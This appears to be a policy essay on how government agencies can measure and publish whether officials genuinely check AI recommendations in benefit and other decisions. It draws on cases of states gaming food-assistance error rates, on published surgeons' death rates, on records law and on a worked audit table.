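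The companies therefore have a financial reason to refuse requests, and clinicians are supposed to keep that incentive in check. Medicare adjusts the companies' pay for the quality of their work, which may help. But counts of approved and refused requests can't show whether the clinicians are an effective check. To show that, Medicare would have to publish how many AI-suggested refusals the clinicians changed to approvals, and what an independent review concluded about the rest.

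### How states distorted their food assistance error rates

For years the agriculture department paid bonuses to states with the lowest or most improved food assistance error rates, and it could fine states with high rates. The states' own reviewers produced the figures. From 2008 several states hired the same consultant, Julie Osnes, to help lower their rates.

Virginia admitted that its reviewers were trained to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. If they couldn't, they were told to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases and 60 are wrong. If they reclassify 20 of those as correct and drop another 20, the state reports 20 errors in 980 cases. Its reported error rate falls from 6 per cent to about 2 per cent without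 any payment becoming more accurate.

Wisconsin used more elaborate methods. According to the Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*, the state admitted to asking claimants leading questions and discouraging them from cooperating, so that it could drop their cases. It also withheld information from the documents that federal reviewers saw, which made the reviewers less likely to detect the other practices.

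Wisconsin re-reviewed cases that its reviewers had marked as errors, with the explicit aim of overturning those findings, so the second reviews could only lower the error rate. This practice is easy to confuse with a second blind review, which can make an error rate more accurate.

Virginia's reviewers had told their supervisors that the methods lacked integrity. The state admitted that their manager pressured and intimidated them into going along, and the employees described threats of dismissal and bad performance reviews.

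Virginia and Wisconsin each repaid about $7 million. Florida paid $17.5 million to settle similar allegations and gave up another $14.7 million in bonuses, according to the Department of Justice. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2021) counted nine settlements totaling more than $67 million by the time Tennessee settled in 2021. The Department of Justice announced that the consultant paid $751,571.

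A nationwide audit by the agriculture department's inspector general exposed the manipulation, with help from state employees who had raised concerns. The states' error rates had been public throughout, but publishing them had not revealed the problem. The department had reported a national rate of 3.66 per cent for 2014. It then published no national rate for two years because it didn't trust the data. When it resumed, the rate for 2017 was 6.3 per cent. Some of that increase may have been real, but much of the earlier success probably came from the way cases were reviewed.

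### Larger penalties for the same number

Congress ended the bonuses in 2018, but it has since tied far more money to the error rate. Under a law passed in July 2025, most states with a rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. The share is 5 per cent for rates from 6 to just under 8 per cent, 10 per cent for rates from 8 to just under 10, and 15 per cent for anything higher. Grocery Dive reports that states can use their rate for either 2025 or 2026.

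A state that pays out $2 billion a year in benefits will owe $200 million if its error rate is 9.9 per cent and $300 million if it is 10 per cent. That tenth of a percentage point represents only $2 million of wrong payments. State samples usually contain around a thousand cases, so chance alone can easily move the rate by more than a tenth of a point. If reviewers find one more large error, it could cost their state more than Virginia, Wisconsin and Florida paid in their settlements combined.

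The law also lets states with an error rate of about 13.3 per cent or more postpone their payments by a year or two, presumably to give the states with the most to fix time to do it. This gives a state at 13.2 per cent a short-term incentive to make slightly more mistakes.

It is too early to know how states will respond. APHSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026), a statement by the association of state welfare agencies, points out that the law passed near the end of the 2025 fiscal year, so the latest rates mostly reflect how states worked before it. The penalties may well persuade some states to buy better software and train their staff. USDA's reviewers also know much more about manipulation than they did in 2008.

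Even honest reviewers can't prevent states from lowering the rate by being harsher to claimants. The payment error rate covers only households that received benefits. Reviewers measure wrongful refusals separately, and the new penalties don't depend on them. Suppose that 1,000 people with complicated circumstances apply, of whom 900 are eligible:

| | Wrongly paid | Wrongly refused | Error rate among those paid | Total mistakes |
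|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office pays everyone | 100 of 1,000 paid | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| Office demands many more documents | 20 of 700 paid | 220 | 2.9% | 240 |

The second office would escape the penalty despite making more than twice as many mistakes. An agency that used AI to flag risky applications could produce the same result by telling its officials to refuse every application it flagged.

### What happened when surgeons' death rates became public

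Researchers have studied the effects of publication more closely in medicine than in public administration. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rate after heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Death rates in New York then fell substantially, and supporters of the reports concluded that publicity had made surgeons and hospitals improve.

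Surgeons could also improve their figures by avoiding patients who were likely to die. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed cardiac surgeons in Pennsylvania, and 63 per cent said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. Adjusting the figures for how ill patients are should remove this incentive, but a surgeon may know that a patient is frailer than the records suggest.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in the two states with similar patients in states that published no such reports. They found that surgeons shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients, that sicker patients fared worse, and that care cost more. The researchers concluded that the reports did harm overall, at least in the short run.

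Publishing surgeons' results doesn't always seem to make them avoid high-risk patients. Bridgewater and colleagues (2007) studied more than 25,000 heart operations in north-west England before and after surgeons' results became public. Death rates fell, and the researchers found no sign that surgeons were operating on fewer high-risk patients. The study had no comparison region, so the fall may have had other causes.

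Benefit officials can't usually choose their claimants, but an official whose personal error rate was published might pass difficult claims to a colleague or put off deciding them. Publishing figures only for the whole office reduces this temptation, although an office could still exclude hard cases from the AI tool and report how well officials did with it on the rest. Publishing the number of excluded cases would make this easier to spot.

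Publishing performance ratings may prompt more improvement than only reporting them to managers. An unusual study in Wisconsin tried to separate the two effects. An alliance of employers published quality ratings for 24 hospitals, while researchers gave some other hospitals in the state their ratings privately and gave the rest none. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) found that the hospitals with public ratings started more projects to improve care than either other group, especially in areas where they had scored badly. Managers seemed to worry about their hospitals' reputations.

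That is reasonable evidence that publicity can motivate managers who already want to do well and know what to fix. It is weaker evidence about government agencies, because hospitals compete for patients, while someone who needs unemployment benefits can't take her claim elsewhere. Pressure on an agency would come mainly from legislators, journalists and the courts.

### What a target for overrides would do

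It would be a mistake for a legislator to respond to a 99 per cent acceptance rate by requiring officials to override at least 10 per cent of recommendations. Suppose the tool is right 98 per cent of the time. Even if officials caught the 2 wrong recommendations in every 100, they would have to override at least 8 correct ones to meet the requirement. At least 8 per cent of their final decisions would then be wrong, compared with 2 per cent if they had accepted every recommendation.

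With a less accurate tool the quota could help, but only if officials can tell which recommendations are wrong. If the tool is right 90 per cent of the time and officials meet the quota by choosing cases at random, 18 per cent of final decisions will be wrong instead of 10. Officials probably wouldn't choose at random, though, because the easiest way to meet a quota is to change something that doesn't matter, such as the date of a first payment, and record it as a modification.

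A limit on overrides would have the opposite fault, because an official who had used up her monthly allowance would have to accept a recommendation she knew was wrong. Managers sometimes want a limit because overrides make decisions less consistent, and they may be right that most overrides are errors.

A high catch rate is a better target, as long as the agency also counts false overrides. The agency would also need someone outside the office to choose the sample and decide the right answers. If an office reviews its own work, its reviewer can record a wrong recommendation that officials accepted as a correct one, which raises the catch rate in the same way that Virginia lowered its error rate.

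## What should an agency record for each decision, and what should it publish?

Existing rules and proposals contain most of what a useful disclosure needs, but no government has combined them. Before using a tool, an agency would show that its officials can catch the tool's mistakes. It would then record each decision, check a sample, and publish the results in a yearly table.

### Evidence before the tool goes live

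Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that agencies should have to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. None of the 41 policy documents he reviewed required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before launch. Under his proposal, the agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Governments would ban some uses. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide alone.

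If officials will work with the algorithm, the agency would test how they use it in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would go ahead only if the tests suggested that decisions would improve and that people could do the checking expected of them. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the City Council has seen a public report and approved it.

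Green also wants to change who takes the blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and insisted that the technology hadn't failed, although he had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators should have checked more carefully, but the chief was responsible for giving them such an unreliable system.

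An agency that promises human oversight is making a factual claim about its staff, so it should test that claim, even though the existing process, in which officials decide alone, never had to pass such a test. If a tool would prevent many mistakes, delaying it for a year of laboratory work would let those mistakes continue. An agency can keep the test short by choosing cases with known answers, including plenty of wrong recommendations. Laboratory results may not last, as Green accepts, so he would also require agencies to monitor how officials use the tool after launch.

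### The record of each decision

Much of the record can follow existing guidance. The ICO tells organisations to log what reviewers did and considered, along with each override and the reasons for it. For solely automated decisions, the ICO also expects a record of whether the person contested the decision and whether it changed as a result. Canadian departments completing the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* should have available any record of the system's recommendations and any explanation the system generated for those recommendations.

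Here is what a full record might look like for an invented claim for help with rent.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool version | 4.2, installed on 3 March |
| Recommendation, and the tool's confidence in it | Refuse because of undeclared income; 71% |
| Official's first view, if she decided before seeing the recommendation | Pay |
| Final decision | Refuse (recommendation accepted) |
| Reason | Bank statement shows deposits of £400 a month |
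| Time spent | 6 minutes |
| Later correction | Reversed on appeal five months later; the deposits were loans from the claimant's sister |

The official gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong recommendation. But her reason shows that she had opened the bank statement and misinterpreted it, so she hadn't accepted the recommendation without checking. The agency might respond by telling officials to ask claimants about regular deposits. Without the reason, it would know only that she had accepted a wrong recommendation.

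Agencies tend to ask for reasons only when officials disagree with a tool, as the Home Office does with its immigration tool, IPIC. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International report that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons, and that the Home Office uses the tool in decisions about people in immigration detention. A reason for accepting a recommendation can be one sentence, but it should cite something in the file. Writing "I agree with the recommendation" or pasting in the tool's own explanation would add nothing. To limit the work, an agency could require a written reason for every decision that goes against the person and for a random sample of the others.

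An agency should record which version of the AI it used for each decision, because suppliers update their software. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, warned in 2021 that a review of an AI system may become outdated when the underlying model changes. If version 4.2 is wrong half as often as version 4.1, the average error rate for a year in which the agency used both won't be accurate for either version.

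Time spent is the weakest of these fields, because an official may accept a recommendation quickly when the case is easy, or may leave a file open while doing something else. It is most useful in extreme cases, such as when an official accepts 40 recommended refusals in ten minutes.

Staff may reasonably object that these records let managers watch them. An official who knows that her manager sees her override rate may start deciding cases with that rate in mind. But the agency can't just leave names out, because it may need to find and reopen the cases of one careless reviewer, and the ICO tells organisations to plan for this. The agency could sensibly replace names with codes that only the audit team can match, and give managers figures for the whole office. It should also tell staff beforehand what would lead it to look up a name.

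### Which AI material counts as an official record?

American federal agencies can lawfully discard some of the material this decision record would need. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Material is likely to be a record if the agency relies on it to make a decision, circulates it among staff or saves it in an agency system for official business. Results that the agency never acts on are probably not records.

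That distinction makes sense for an employee who asks a chatbot a few questions and then changes topic. How it applies is less clear when an official considers a recommendation and rejects it. She used the recommendation in official business, but her agency might argue that it did not act on it. If an agency kept the accepted recommendations and deleted the rejected ones, its acceptance rate would appear to be 100 per cent.

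Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If an AI-written draft of a refusal letter counts as intermediary, the agency could delete it once an official signed the final letter, and nobody could then check what she had changed. The guidance gives agencies grounds for keeping such drafts, since their records policies must protect the rights of people affected and allow congressional scrutiny, but it leaves most of these judgements to each agency. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions shield their decisions from oversight.

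The U.S. Army has a stricter rule. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires those who run its AI systems to retain all user interactions as official records, including prompts and the content the AI produces. Across the whole government, that rule would preserve a huge number of trivial records. More than 3.4 million people across government were using AI in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, and many of them were presumably using it for routine tasks such as editing emails. To measure deference, agencies would need to keep only the recommendations and drafts that an official saw while deciding someone's case, whether or not she used them, until the time for appeals and audits had passed.

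### What counts as a modification?

An agency must decide what "modified" means before it starts counting, and the definition depends on what the tool produces.

Suppose a tool scores risk from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or higher triggers a home visit. An official who raises a score from 58 to 62 causes a visit, while one who raises it from 70 to 85 changes only the number. The agency should count both as modifications but report separately how many crossed the threshold, and in which direction. If it reported only the total, hundreds of adjustments that had no effect could make officials look independent of the tool.

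When the AI recommends a sum of money, such as a repayment, changing it by a few pence shouldn't count as a modification. An agency could ignore changes below a set amount, as America's food assistance programme does with small errors. A larger change would be a modification, and a finding that the person owed nothing would be a rejection. Where a recommendation has several parts, as in Michigan's fraud cases, the agency should record the response to each part.

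Officials edit nearly every AI draft, so the number of words they change is a poor measure of whether they followed it. Inserting "not" before "armed" in a police report could change the outcome of a trial, while an officer may rewrite 300 words in his own style without altering any facts. A better rule would count a draft as accepted if the final text keeps all its facts, reasons and conclusions, as modified if the official adds, removes or changes any of them, and as rejected if the official reverses the conclusion or starts again.

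An agency needs both versions to apply this rule. California's SB 524, a law on police reports, requires police to keep the first AI-written draft for as long as the official report, according to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document produced solely by AI, and the official report as the version the officer signs. An earlier text of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have also required the software to keep every change.

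The first and final versions should be enough to show what changed overall, though not how the officer arrived at the final version. Keeping both would still reveal more than some software does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complains that one report-writing product deliberately obscures which parts the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. A reviewer would still have to judge whether each edit changed a fact, but could do this for a few hundred pairs of documents a year.

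### A published table

Suppose a benefits agency's tool makes 12,000 recommendations in a year. Officials accept 10,800, modify 600 and reject 600. The agency then audits a random sample from each group by blind re-review.

| Official's response | Recommendations | Share found wrong in the audit | Estimated number wrong | Estimated number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10,800 | 5% | 540 | 10,260 |
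| Modified | 600 | 50% | 300 | 300 |
| Rejected | 600 | 60% | 360 | 240 |
| Total | 12,000 | 10% | 1,200 | 10,800 |

The acceptance rate is 90 per cent. The other two rates follow from the last two columns:

catch rate = (300 + 360) ÷ 1,200 = 55%

false override rate = (300 + 240) ÷ 10,800 = 5%

Officials were therefore 11 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. With a tool this accurate, overrides do more good than harm only if that ratio is above nine, so the officials' overrides were only just worthwhile.

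To calculate how many final decisions were wrong, we have to assume that overriding a wrong recommendation always corrected it and that overriding a right one always introduced an error. On that assumption, 1,080 decisions were wrong, because officials accepted 540 wrong recommendations and overrode 540 right ones. That is 9 per cent of decisions, compared with 10 per cent for the tool alone.

The first part of that assumption matters a lot, because officials may replace one wrong answer with another. If they did so in more than about 18 per cent of the 660 catches, there would be at least 120 extra errors, and the officials would have done no better than the tool. The auditors should therefore check the final decisions directly, which takes little extra time because they have already worked out the right answers.

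If the auditors checked 400 accepted, 100 modified and 100 rejected recommendations, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way for the catch rate and 0.7 points for the false override rate. The officials' one-point improvement on the tool would have a margin of about 1.3 points, so it could be due to chance. Accepted cases don't affect that comparison, because the official and the tool gave the same answer, so an agency that wants to know whether overrides helped should check more of them. Checking 300 modified and 300 rejected recommendations would reduce the margin to about 0.6 points. These margins don't allow for mistakes by the auditors.

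The agency should also break down its figures by group. Suppose that 3,000 of the claimants needed an interpreter. The tool was wrong about 450 of them, and officials caught 180 of those errors, or 40 per cent. For the other 9,000 claimants, officials caught 480 of 750 errors, or 64 per cent. The overall rate of 55 per cent hides this difference. Green proposes that agencies track racial disparities in overrides in particular. The audit would need a large enough sample from each group, which adds to the cost, so the agency should choose a few groups where it has reason to expect a difference. It should also separate recommendations to pay from recommendations to refuse.

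Publishing figures for small groups can reveal individual decisions. If a rural office reports that it handled three claims from people of one nationality and rejected the tool's advice to pay one of them, neighbours may be able to guess whom it refused. The agency can leave out any figure below a minimum such as 10, but readers may recover it by subtraction. If the office made 40 overrides and the table shows 22 and 15 for two of the three groups, the missing number must be 3. Combining figures from several offices or years usually solves this. Individual case records should stay confidential, but each claimant should be able to see her own.

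The table compares officials with the tool, but the agency also needs **an unaided baseline**, which shows how officials would do without it. ACUS advises agencies to ask whether an AI system outperforms the alternatives, including the status quo. Suppose officials record a first decision, before seeing the tool's output, in a random sample of cases. If 14 per cent of those first decisions are wrong, the tool has helped, because only 9 per cent of final decisions are wrong. If only 7 per cent are wrong, the tool has made decisions worse, even though officials catch more than half of its errors.

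The agency should also add notes to the table explaining how the auditors chose their sample, what they treated as the right answer, and which version of the tool was in use. The notes should include the number of cases that officials put on hold or kept out of the tool. As appeals finish, the agency should revise the figures for earlier years.

### Would the figures help fraudsters or expose suppliers' secrets?

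Two British cases help to distinguish information that people could exploit from information they couldn't. In the first, the Home Office used eight criteria to decide which couples to investigate for sham marriages. It released two, the age difference between the partners and the number of journeys they had taken together, but withheld the rest. The Upper Tribunal upheld the refusal in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024). The lower tribunal had found that people who understood the criteria could adapt their behaviour. This is plausible, since a couple who knew that shared journeys counted in their favour could take more trips together.

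The department had nevertheless released most of its equality assessment, including a graph of how the system affected different nationalities. It said it had disclosed the age criterion because age is protected by discrimination law and the public should be able to see how officials justified using it. So the Home Office accepted that it could publish results by group while keeping other criteria secret.

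In the second case, Thomas Elsbury asked HMRC, the British tax authority, for information about its use of language models in checking claims for research tax credits, including its guidelines on human oversight. According to the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), HMRC at first confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it. The dispute was later about whether HMRC had to say if it held any. The tribunal decided in August 2025 that the regulator had given too much weight to "unsubstantiated and unevidenced" risks of fraud, as Ropes & Gray's *When Tax Meets Automation* reports. The ruling doesn't entitle anyone to the details of how HMRC picks claims, but it suggests that an agency citing fraud should explain how somebody could use the particular figure it wants to withhold.

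Most of the worked table would pass that test. The main exception is the catch rate for false claims that the tool recommended paying. An agency could publish the catch rate for wrongful refusals and give the other figure to its auditors and a parliamentary committee.

An agency can calculate everything in the table from the tool's outputs, its officials' decisions and the audit, so suppliers who object that their software is a trade secret would not have to reveal source code or training data. Secrecy becomes an obstacle if the contract prevents the agency from exporting those outputs or testing the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to get legal advice on whether trade secrets limit their ability to test a system. ACUS goes further and advises agencies not to sign a contract for a proprietary system unless they are confident that people inside and outside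 the agency will have adequate access to information about it. The contract should also require the supplier to announce each new version and allow the agency to publish error rates. These terms are much easier to get before the agency depends on the product.

### What if an agency can't afford the reviewers?

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about IT tools and AI agents, not decisions about benefits, and he wanted strict limits on what an agent could do unsupervised. An adviser at the border agency supported human review at the same event. But any benefits office that loses staff while its caseload stays the same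 will face a similar choice about whether to keep human review.

The worked table would help such an office decide. If officials spend 20 minutes on each of the 12,000 recommendations, they spend 4,000 hours to prevent 120 wrong decisions, or about 33 hours for each error avoided. That may be well worth the time if a wrong decision leaves a family without rent money, but not if it delays a parking permit by a week. An audit of 600 cases at an hour each would add 600 hours, or 15 per cent. That is a lot of time for an office already short of people, but without the audit it can't tell whether the other 4,000 hours prevent any errors.

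The office might also be able to use less of its reviewers' time. Suppose the tool reports low confidence in 2,000 of its recommendations, and these include 800 of the 1,200 wrong ones. Officials could spend an hour on each of those 2,000 cases, which would take half as long in total as reviewing every case briefly. If they caught 70 per cent of the 800 errors, they would catch 560, compared with 660 under the old arrangement, and they might overturn fewer correct recommendations. But the other 10,000 decisions would no longer involve a human. In Britain, the ICO would treat those with significant effects as automated decisions, so the legal safeguards for such decisions would apply.

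Admitting this would be better than keeping a nominal reviewer who has no time to read the file. Cuts also strengthen Green's case for testing first. An agency that justified a tool by promising that officials would check it should have to justify the tool again if it can no longer pay them to do so.

### Which tools need the full table?

Fully auditing every spreadsheet and chatbot would waste money. The simplest way to choose which tools to audit is to ask whether they influence a decision that significantly affects someone. Agencies could adopt the ICO's examples as a list, including decisions on benefits, housing support, visas, tax bills and penalties. A tool that only flags cases for checking can also qualify. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) gives the example of a system that wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious, which delays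 payment while staff investigate.

| What the tool does | What the agency should publish |
|---|---|
| Recommends or scores in decisions with significant effects on people | The full table each year, with an audit |
| Summarises or drafts material for those decisions | Counts of drafts accepted, modified and rejected, plus the share of a random sample that contained a serious error |
| Sorts or prioritises routine work without affecting the result | Counts only |
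| Decides without an official | The audited error rate, since there is no acceptance rate |
| Has no bearing on decisions about people, such as a tide predictor | An entry in the register |

Canada already scales its requirements in a similar way. The questionnaire that sets a system's impact level has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and a department that answers them well enough has 15 per cent deducted from its risk score. For example, a system with 90 points has 53 per cent of the maximum and is at Level III ("high impact"). The deduction reduces its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. A disclosure rule should use the score before the deduction, because otherwise an agency could avoid publishing evidence about its safeguards by promising that they were good.

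Some important tools handle too few cases for the percentages to be reliable. If a tool makes 80 recommendations a year about removing children from their parents, and 10 per cent of them are wrong, there are only eight errors for officials to catch. With so few cases, the agency could have a second official review all 80 without seeing the tool's recommendations. It should give the results to an independent inspector each year, and publish them once it has combined enough years of cases to protect the families' privacy.
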